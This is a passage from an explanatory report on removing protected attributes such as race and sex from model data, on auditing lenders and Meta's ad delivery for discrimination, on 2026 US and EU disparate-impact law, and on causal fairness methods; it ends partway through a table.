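Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, but very little about sex and age. The adversary probably failed because the encoder kept changing while the adversary was learning, whereas the new classifier learned from a fixed encoder. Elazar and Goldberg also suspected that information remained because some words strongly linked to one group appear too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

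Using larger adversaries, higher values of λ or several adversaries at once did not remove all the protected information. Five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task at all. These results concern what the network encodes, but the sentiment classifier had little reason to use race, because race was unrelated to sentiment in the balanced data.

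### Linear erasure

Linear erasure edits the numbers a trained model has already produced. An early version, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. This can destroy a lot of unrelated information. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used it to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of the language model BERT. After twenty rounds had deleted 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

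Their own method, LEACE, needed to remove only 17 dimensions, and for an attribute with two groups it removes just one. It relies on a theorem: a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activations. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average point, so if those points coincide, it has nothing to separate. LEACE makes them coincide with the smallest possible change to the activations x:

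r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from x.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors trained in the usual way. Suppose one activation is always 0 for group B, and is −1 or 1 equally often for group A. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression would give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to A. But squaring the activation identifies the group exactly, and a decision tree could do the same with two cut-offs.

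He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much this matters, using photographs of faces and four vision models. They applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, where one attribute was to be predicted and the other hidden. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for the hidden attribute, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. A lender that tested its data with a linear classifier after erasure could conclude that the attribute was gone, then use the data in a model that could still infer it.

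Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

Equalising the averages of whole groups can also leave differences between the groups among people with the same outcome. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the online biographies described earlier. The typical gap between women and men in how often a classifier correctly identified their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the altered data, the gap rose to 0.158. This may be because LEACE equalises the averages for all women and all men, whereas the gap compares women and men in the same occupation.

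He et al. examined this problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. They wanted other researchers to be able to detect a collapsed lung, but not a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, as did 11% of those without. The last column of the table is for a variant of LEACE they designed to equalise the averages within each diagnosis.

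| What a classifier predicts (AUC) | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the images still predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.804 overall and 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so they revealed more about the tube than the diagnosis does. An auditor who saw only the overall figure could miss this, because the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. The variant hides the tube about as well from someone who knows the diagnosis, and reduces a linear classifier's accuracy much less. Another published method subtracts the average difference between groups from each person's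 data. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made tubes easier for a neural network to detect than they were with no erasure.

### Sharma's test and adjuster

Sharma proposes a test to find the values of a feature that reveal the most about a protected attribute, and a way to alter features that fail the test. Upstart funded the work and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

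The test divides a feature into regions, such as its separate categories or ten equal slices of customers, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. It flags the feature if that share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all customers. B is the strength of evidence required, or how many times more common the region must be among members than among everyone else. With B at 19, the threshold for a group that makes up half of all customers is 9.5/10, or 95%. For a group that makes up 3%, it is 0.57/1.54, or 37%. If the lender used 95% for both, a region would have to be about 614 times as common among members of the small group before the test flagged it.

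Sharma leaves the choice of B to each lender. One suggestion is to base it on features such as credit scores, which differ between groups but which lenders already treat as acceptable. A lender could therefore choose a B high enough to pass the features it most wants to keep. In Sharma's own example, a B of 3 set the threshold at 28%, and the test flagged education in the Californian census data as a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. A B of 19 would have raised the threshold to 72%, and education would have passed.

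Sharma adds a correction to each person's value for a flagged feature instead of dropping the feature. A second model, the adjuster, calculates the correction from the person's other features. Its training penalises a high group share in any region, and also large corrections so that the feature keeps some of its predictive value. The adjuster needs data on the group only during training.

In the simulations, every flagged feature passed the test after adjustment. When a feature was a strong predictor, adjusting it kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that dropping it would have lost. In the census data, a moderate setting kept about three quarters of the accuracy and reduced the largest group share from 29% to about 16%, not far above the category's overall share of 12%. Adding enough random noise to reduce the share to 20% removed all of the feature's predictive value.

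The test examines one feature at a time, so combinations of features can still reveal the group. The phone in worlds 1 and 2 would pass with B at 19, because phone 1 is only four times as common in group A as in B. But a combination of three independent traces like it would be 64 times as common in A, and a customer with all three would have a 98% chance of belonging to A. Sharma acknowledges this gap and suggests that lenders test for disparate impact separately.

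Combining features may also undo the adjustment. The adjustment depends only on features that the credit model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn to calculate it and recover the original feature. Sharma measured only what the adjusted feature reveals by itself.

### When the lender has to guess the group

All these methods need data on the protected attribute, at least during setup. Lenders that don't have it often use an estimate, such as race inferred from surname and address. Errors in the estimate make features look less predictive of the attribute than they are. In one of Sharma's examples, a region where 95% of people belong to the group appears to have 86%. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate, but this does not work if the feature is also an input to the estimate, as ZIP code may be.

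Generali Lince and colleagues prove that a lender can treat the guessed groups equally without treating the true groups even roughly equally. A version of their counterexample has 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The lender correctly guesses that 80 applicants belong to A and labels everyone else as B, including the other 20 members of A. It then adjusts its scores so that half of each guessed group gets a high score, which means 40 of the 80 and 60 of the 120. The 20 mislabelled members of A happen to rank near the top of the 120, so all of them get high scores. In total, 60 of the 100 members of A get high scores, compared with 40 of the 100 members of B, a gap of 20 percentage points even though 90% of the guesses are right.

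A rule that is fair when given people's true groups may be unfair when given guesses. On data about law students' grades and local crime rates, Generali Lince and colleagues found that using probabilities of group membership reduced group differences with less loss of accuracy than using a single best guess. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) argues that guessed groups also distort measurements of existing disparities.

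### The cost of complete removal

Even a method that worked perfectly would reduce accuracy if the features that predict the outcome also differ between groups. In world 2, owners of phone 1 default more often whichever group they belong to, so phone type is not just a stand-in for the group. But 80% of A and only 20% of B own phone 1. Suppose the shop replaces phone type with a code that must be equally common in both groups, and it doesn't know anyone's group. It must assign the code at the same rate to owners of both phones, or the code would be more common in one group. The code then carries no information about the phone, and the shop can only predict a 3% default rate for everyone.

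With more features, a lender may be able to keep some of the signal. But Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that it cannot keep any if it also wants the features to be equally common in both groups among defaulters, and equally common among payers. Suppose 4% of A and 2% of B default, and a trace appears among a share u of defaulters and a share v of payers, whichever group they belong to. Its overall frequency is then

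A: 0.04u + 0.96v

B: 0.02u + 0.98v

The difference is 0.02(u − v), which is zero only if u equals v, but then the trace is equally common among defaulters and payers and does not help to predict default. He and colleagues prove a similar result for linear predictors. In the X-rays, LEACE could equalise the averages for patients with and without tubes only by removing the linear signal for a collapsed lung or leaving some difference among patients with the same diagnosis.

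The same calculation suggests that partial removal may be enough. If the trace appears among 60% of defaulters and 20% of payers, it is a useful predictor, but it appears among 21.6% of group A and 20.8% of group B. A lender that allows this difference of 0.8 percentage points keeps the whole signal. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the best achievable signal grows in proportion to the group difference a lender allows, and that the same signal requires a larger difference when the groups' default rates are further apart.

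Partial removal can also greatly reduce what a model gains from inferring the group. In world 1, the gap between the groups' average scores depends on the square of the difference in phone ownership. If altering the phone field reduced that difference from 60 percentage points to 30, and the shop retrained its model, the gap would fall from 0.72 points to 0.18. Many features weakened in this way could still have a large combined effect.

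A lender that accepts partial removal must also decide whose scores to change. Generali Lince and colleagues compare two ways of reducing a disparity in predictions. The first moves everyone's prediction part of the way towards equality. The second makes predictions fully equal where that requires only small changes and leaves the rest unchanged, so the people furthest from equal treatment may get no correction.

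## Audits of lenders and advertisers

A lender that removes only some of the information about race from its data still needs to know how its decisions affect each racial group. Regulators and civil rights organisations want to know too. But except for mortgages, American lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants their race, so an auditor usually has to estimate it before comparing approvals or interest rates.

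### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual method is BISG, which combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with figures on where members of each race live. US regulators relied on such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013, when they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million to borrowers. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* gives the formula:

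P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) · P(g|r) / Σ_r′ P(r′|s) · P(g|r′)

In this formula, r is a race, s is a surname and g is the area where the person lives. P(r|s) is the share of people with surname s who are of race r, and P(g|r) is the share of people of race r who live in area g. The denominator adds up the same product for every race, so that the probabilities sum to 100%.

Take an applicant called Jackson, of 14 Mill Road. The figures below are invented.

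| Race | Share of Jacksons | Members living in the area, per 100,000 nationally | Product | BISG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 53% | 2 | 1.06 | 29% |
| White | 40% | 6 | 2.40 | 65% |
| Other | 7% | 3 | 0.21 | 6% |

From the surname alone, Jackson is most likely to be Black. The address reverses this estimate, because a white American is three times as likely as a Black American to live in the area. If Jackson moved to an area where 10 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans live, and the figure for other groups stayed the same, the estimated probability that Jackson is Black would be 84%.

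The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group. This is often untrue, for example when relatives who share a surname live near each other. A newer version, BIFSG, adds first names and makes a similar assumption about them.

### How errors in the estimates distort an audit

An auditor can use these probabilities to assign a race to everyone above a cut-off, such as 80%, and leave out everyone else. Or the auditor can use them as weights, counting Jackson as 29% of a Black applicant and 65% of a white one.

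Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications from Northside, where 90% of applicants are Black, and 1,000 from Southside, where 20% are. The rest are white. To keep the example simple, the auditor ignores surnames and so assigns everyone in Northside a 90% probability of being Black. One lender approves 50% of applicants in Northside and 80% in Southside, whatever their race. The other approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants in both places.

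| | True gap in approval | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that treats neighbours alike | 21 points | 30 points | 21 points |
| Lender that favours white applicants everywhere | 20 points | 14 points | 10 points |

Labels exaggerate the gap at the first lender because they count Southside's Black applicants, who do well, as white. Both methods understate the gap at the second lender because the auditor is comparing areas and cannot see that the lender treats neighbours of different races differently. Weights give the right answer when race makes no difference within an area, but miss half of the gap when it does.

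*Fairness under unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions under which labels and weights overstate or understate a disparity. Several earlier studies of real loans had found that BISG exaggerated disparities, as the paper's analysis predicts when differences between areas matter most. The paper also shows that results from labels depend heavily on the cut-off. In the example, raising it from 80% to 85% would leave nobody labelled white, so the auditor would have no comparison to make.

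Auditors often use regression to compare people who are similar in other respects. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tests this method with 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. It assigns each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, then measures racial gaps using both reported race and BIFSG labels.

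The labels were right for 81% of voters overall, but 32% of Black voters were labelled white. The average premium for people labelled Black also includes the 22% of them who are white. This mixing alone would shrink the premium gap between Black and white voters from $2.66 a month to $1.71. Yet the regression on labels produced a larger gap than the true one, with or without adjustment for other factors.

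| Adjusted for | Gap using reported race | Gap using BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

This is probably because the errors follow geography. BIFSG tends to assign people in a mostly Black area to the Black group, and premiums in such areas differ for reasons the regression does not fully capture. For Hispanic voters, the unadjusted error was in the opposite direction, with a gap of $3.32 instead of $3.55. These premiums could differ by race only through ZIP code, age and sex, as with the lender that treats neighbours alike. An insurer that treated neighbours differently could produce the opposite error.

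An auditor can report a range of possible disparities instead of a single figure. Better still, a trusted third party could hold records of people's self-reported race and run the comparison without sharing those records with the company.

### Testing the model as well as its decisions

An outcome audit needs only a lender's decisions and some estimate of race. An auditor with access to the model can also search it for a component that acts as a proxy. Anupam Datta and colleagues, whose work on proxy discrimination supplied the earlier example of the relationship status field, require two things of such a component:

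- **Association:** its value helps to predict the protected attribute.
- **Influence:** the decision often changes when the auditor replaces the component's value with that of a randomly chosen person and leaves the rest of the model's inputs alone.

A component of a model is a harmful proxy for sex only if it both reveals a person's sex and affects decisions. A component that is equally common among women and men is not a proxy for sex, even if it affects every decision.

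Suppose the shop in the phone example declines anyone with a predicted risk above 3%. Phone type explains 36% of the variation in group membership, and swapping a customer's phone for a random customer's changes the decision half the time. Phone type is therefore both associated with group membership and influential in the decision. The result is the same in worlds 1 and 2, so someone still has to judge whether the shop has a good reason to use phone type.

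Unlike Sharma's test of single features, the search also covers combinations. In a decision tree, it can find a branch that uses phone and email provider together, even if neither reveals the group alone. For models that add up weighted features, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) lets a component include any fraction of each feature's contribution. This creates infinitely many candidates, so the paper turns the search into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

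This kind of audit can also find effects that cancel each other out, which a comparison of average scores would miss. In the earlier example of women with short purchase histories, it could find the part of the model that adds ten points back. However, the auditor must choose minimum levels of association and influence, so the audit could miss many weak proxies that each fall below those levels but have a large effect together.

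### Upstart and Earnest

Upstart's credit model has had an unusually detailed public audit. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed that Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, would monitor the company's lending.

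The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. Using estimated race, it found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. It also searched for less discriminatory alternatives, models that predict default about as well but produce a smaller gap. It found candidates, but the monitorship ended without the firm and Upstart agreeing on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

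The legal standard at the time offered little help. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer advocacy group, quotes that standard, which allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect if it served a legitimate business purpose and no less disparate method could reasonably serve that purpose "as well". People disagreed about what "as well" means when two models differ slightly in accuracy.

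One answer is to treat two models as equal if the difference between them is within the margin of error. If a lender's model has an AUC of 0.700, give or take 0.010, an alternative with an AUC of 0.695 would pass. With ten times as much test data, the margin would shrink to about 0.003 and the same alternative would fail, although its cost to the business would be the same. A lender could also lose a little accuracy each time it retrained the model, until the total loss was large. A fixed tolerance, expressed in money or extra defaults, would avoid both problems, though someone would still have to choose it.

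In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting had used the average default rate of students from each applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had not tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires the company to test its models and keep written policies for governing them.

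A college's default rate may predict repayment for reasons unrelated to race, such as low graduate earnings, and still burden some groups more than others. Under a disparate-impact rule, the lender then has to justify using the rate, so the attorney general did not need to show that the model had inferred anyone's race.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Advertising audits face an additional problem because the platform, not the advertiser, decides which members of an audience see an advertisement. The US government sued Meta over this in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the settlement approved that month required Meta to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. Meta also had to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements, remove targeting options related to protected characteristics,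 and build a system later named the Variance Reduction System.

The system compares two sets of figures. If women received half of all the advertisements that Meta recently showed to people eligible for a particular housing advertisement, women's eligible ratio is 0.5. If they receive 60% of the impressions of that advertisement, meaning the times it appears on a screen, their delivery ratio is 0.6. The variance is

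½ · Σ_g |eligible ratio of g − delivery ratio of g|

where the sum runs over the groups. Here it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race with BISG.

Meta and the government agreed on what share of advertisements must stay within a given variance. Among housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, 91.7% must have a variance by sex of 10% or less, and 81% must meet the same limit for estimated race.

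To reach these targets, Meta raises or lowers its bid on the advertiser's behalf each time an advertisement competes for a place on someone's screen. The software that chooses the direction receives the latest measurement of variance and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex. The embedding must still carry some information about race and sex, since the software could not otherwise shift impressions from one group to another. Meta uses this redundant encoding to reduce the disparity, though the same kind of encoding can also cause disparities.

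In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) identified several ways to meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see an advertisement. The targets are based on impressions rather than the number of people reached, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if the eligible ratios for men and women are equal.

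The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues studied a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, because Meta publishes data on them, and found that the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. Meta could therefore leave out the largest housing advertisements and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement permits this, but they don't show that Meta does it.

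They also tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care, golf and university courses. One advertisement in each pair carried a housing label, which switches the system on. Each advertisement ran for a day on a $20 budget. The target audiences were North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of women and men.

In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs that measured sex, variance was below 5% even without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the housing label. Those advertisements were therefore bound to look fairly close to the target on average, but this does not explain why they were so consistent with one another.

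On average, Meta's system also reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. The researchers examined six pairs for the hair product, which Meta otherwise showed disproportionately to Black users and women. In four of them, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement when the system was on. Imana and colleagues found that another method, which splits the advertiser's budget, reached more people from every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The loss of reach therefore results from Meta's design and is not an unavoidable effect of balancing an audience.

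Meta also applies the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement does not cover, but there it changed the racial makeup of audiences much less. The hair advertisement's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 55% to 60% Black with a job or credit label, and about 43% to 44% Black with a housing label.

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act applies beyond that date, but the numerical targets came from the settlement. The job and credit advertisements never had binding targets, so they are the best available evidence of how the system might perform for housing without them. The evidence is weak, however, because it covers only one product and three audiences.

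### American law in 2026

Federal agencies have stopped pursuing cases based on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's change to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation calls disparate impact the "effects test", and the new text, set out in the bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

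This wording covers deliberate masking, but not a model that infers ethnicity without anyone intending it. It is less clear whether the wording covers a lender that learns of the inference from an audit and keeps the model. In a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply that definition here, a lender that keeps the model for its accuracy may lack the required intention.

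Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using estimated race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, followed on 7 August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the FTC committed not to pursue disparate-impact claims "in any context", though it will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce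 disparate impact* reports that the commission also changed three earlier settlements with car dealers and an associate, and will no longer monitor or enforce them.

An agency's reading of a statute does not bind the courts, and two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the bureau did not properly weigh costs and benefits, and that the acting director had no authority to issue it. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

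Disparate-impact claims are still available under other laws. The Supreme Court upheld them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so they can still be brought over mortgages. However, the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. Employment law explicitly allows these claims. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, NCLC points to state law, with strong statutes in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York.

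In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, which took effect in late 2025. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It called New Jersey's approach the most "expansive and aggressive" in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

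### The dispute over disparate impact

The dispute is partly about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in housing and employment cases. NCLC replies that the Court used the same phrase in 1971 when it first recognised disparate impact, that Congress had that decision in mind, and that regulators and courts read the Act as covering disparate impact for almost 50 years.

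The practical objections are more relevant to predictive models. The FTC argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so a firm can protect itself only by balancing its results by race, which may itself be unlawful discrimination. It adds that intentional discrimination is already illegal and that courts are good at recognising pretexts. The CFPB fears that the doctrine discourages lenders from adopting models that could extend credit to more people.

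Supporters answer that intention is hard to prove, particularly when a model makes the decision. They also say that the doctrine does not demand equal results, because a lender can defend a disparity by showing a business need. And lending to one applicant need not mean refusing another, because credit, unlike university admission, is not limited to a fixed number of places.

The FTC is right that a disparity does not show what caused it, as worlds 1 and 2 illustrate. The FTC also claims that cases about intention are sufficient, but such cases cannot address the inference that the averaging formula describes, because it occurs without any intention or pretext for a court to uncover. If the doctrine disappears, a model that reconstructs race by accident will be lawful no matter how much it relies on race.

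The concern about racial balancing is stronger, but it depends on how a lender responds to an audit. Setting a different cut-off for each race treats individuals differently because of their race. A lender can avoid this by choosing between two equally accurate models that each apply one rule to everyone, but it still takes race into account when it chooses. American courts have not yet settled whether lenders may do so.

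The FTC also objects to BISG, citing high error rates for minorities. The North Carolina results support this in part, since the labels exaggerated the gap between Black and white voters by about 30%. But BISG can also hide a lender's discrimination between neighbours, so its errors do not always make the lender look worse. Regulators would need BISG less if lenders could record race for testing.

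### European rules on inferred and recorded data

European law creates a similar conflict between privacy and testing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, where a spouse's name could reveal an official's sexual orientation.

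On a broad reading, the judgment could apply to much of what an online shop records, since purchases and Likes can also reveal religion or sexual orientation. It is less clear how the judgment applies to a model that predicts loan defaults and gives slightly lower scores to people of one religion without labelling anyone by religion. Age and sex are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a European lender can more easily record them for testing.

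An exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include most credit scoring of individuals and the targeting of job advertisements. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, and may not let other parties have access to it. The ban on sharing access makes the exception much more useful to a company testing itself than to an outside auditor. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk.

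### What an audit can detect and what it cannot prevent

An auditor can detect a disparity given reliable data on race and enough applicants, and can often find the features behind it given access to the model. Disparities are harder to detect in small groups, even when race is on record. If a lender approves about 60% of 200 Black applicants, the margin of error is nearly seven percentage points, so a five-point gap with white applicants could be due to chance.

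The auditor must also be able to check the company's figures. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, works from totals that Meta supplies. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse runs no test advertisements and receives no data on costs. It could confirm that Meta had met every target without discovering that fewer people were seeing the advertisements.

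Even a thorough audit describes one version of a model during one period. If the lender retrains the model on new behavioural data, it may infer race from features that did not exist at the time of the audit. Repeating the audit would reveal this only after the retrained model had scored some applicants. An auditor also cannot make a company act on the findings, as the Upstart monitorship showed, unless a court, a regulator or a contract gives them some force.

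## Causal methods for separating legitimate signals from proxies

An auditor can show that a score depends on phone type and that phone ownership differs between groups. Deciding whether to stop using phone type also requires explaining why it predicts default. Causal methods make that explanation explicit, usually as a diagram of what affects what, and then use it to test or change the model. Their results depend on the explanation being correct.

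### A causal graph for a lender

In a causal graph, an arrow from income to default means that income directly affects default. Suppose the online shop knows its customers' incomes as well as their phones, and draws these arrows:

- **Group → income:** employers pay members of group A less.
- **Income → default:** people with little money miss more payments.
- **Income → phone:** phone 1 is cheap.
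- **Group → phone:** the maker of phone 1 advertises mainly to group A.
- **Group → default:** members of A have less stable jobs, which the shop does not record.

The shop's model receives income and phone type and produces a score. Group membership can then affect the score along three paths.

| Path | Case for allowing it | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Group → income → score | Income affects whether people can repay | The pay gap may itself come from discrimination |
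| Group → income → phone → score | The phone adds information if recorded incomes are inaccurate | It carries the same pay gap into the score |
| Group → phone → score | It makes the score more accurate | The phone helps only by indicating the group |

People have to judge which paths are acceptable, because the causal graph doesn't determine this. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) borrow the legal term "business necessity" for the paths that a decision-maker may use. They discuss admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14% more likely to be admitted than women. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and within departments their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own will accept the path from sex to admission through department, but someone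 who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects may not.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) removes the effects of different sets of causal paths from the same data, depending on which paths count as business necessities. The groups' average predictions are closest to equal when no path counts as a necessity, and a given score corresponds more closely to the same risk in each group when every path except the direct one counts.

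Even when a lender is allowed to use a causal path, its decisions can enlarge the group difference transmitted along that path. In world 2, average scores differ by 0.72 percentage points, but a shop that declines everyone scoring above 3% would decline 80% of A and 20% of B. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes weak business necessity, under which decisions may pass on the difference in risk but not enlarge it, from strong business necessity, under which a cut-off may enlarge it.

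### Proxy discrimination as an intervention

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys earlier definitions, some based on statistics, some on causes and some on intentions, and concludes that no single one is clearly right. An influential causal definition comes from Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. Someone first labels certain variables as proxies, meaning that the protected attribute affects them and that they should not affect the score. The model is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

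P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Here R is the score, and do(P = p) means setting the proxy P to p for everyone, regardless of what would normally determine it. The distribution of scores must be the same for every value of p.

If the proxy does not affect any of the model's other inputs, leaving it out is enough. Otherwise the model has to cancel its influence. Suppose phone 1 has a poor keyboard that adds two typing errors to each order, and the model penalises typing errors. Deleting phone type from the data would still leave owners of phone 1 with worse scores. The shop should instead give the model both variables and subtract two errors for each owner of phone 1. In the linear case, Kilbertus and colleagues derive

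R = λ(X − βP)

where X is the number of errors, β is the number that the phone adds, and λ is the weight on errors. The shop has to know β. It cannot simply compare the errors of people with different phones, because group membership may affect both phone and typing.

Kilbertus and colleagues did not try the method on data, but the dialect experiment by Hofmann and colleagues comes close to applying the definition. If dialect counts as a proxy for race, the language models in that experiment do not meet it, because the rate at which they convicted defendants changed with dialect.

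The result depends on which variables are labelled as proxies. If the shop labels phone type a proxy, a model based only on phones fails in both worlds. The only prediction that passes is then 3% for everyone, even in world 2, where phone type is informative within each group. A variable that nobody has labelled passes automatically, however much it reveals about the protected attribute. This is a serious weakness with browsing histories, because a model can combine hundreds of weak clues.

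Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a stricter rule, which treats every path from the attribute as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable". A resolving variable, such as choice of department, is one whose link to the attribute people accept as non-discriminatory. This rule requires a list of acceptable variables, which may be easier to write than a list of proxies.

### Counterfactual fairness

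Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a particular person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Their condition is

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. A is the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features and Ŷ the prediction. U stands for background factors that help determine X, such as a person's temperament. The calculation has three steps:

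1. Estimate the person's background factors from their group and features.
2. Change the group and leave the background factors as they are.
3. Work out what the person's features, and then the prediction, would have been.

Features that depend on the group therefore change with it. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of that race, so its model is unfair even though it leaves out race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that includes race in its regression can subtract race's contribution to the choice of colour. The remainder reflects aggressiveness, so the prices satisfy counterfactual fairness.

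Kusner and colleagues applied the idea to 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affect all of these, so no recorded feature was safe to use directly. One of their models estimated each student's hidden "knowledge". Another predicted test scores and earlier grades from race and sex, and used only the variation that race and sex did not explain.

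| Model | Typical prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
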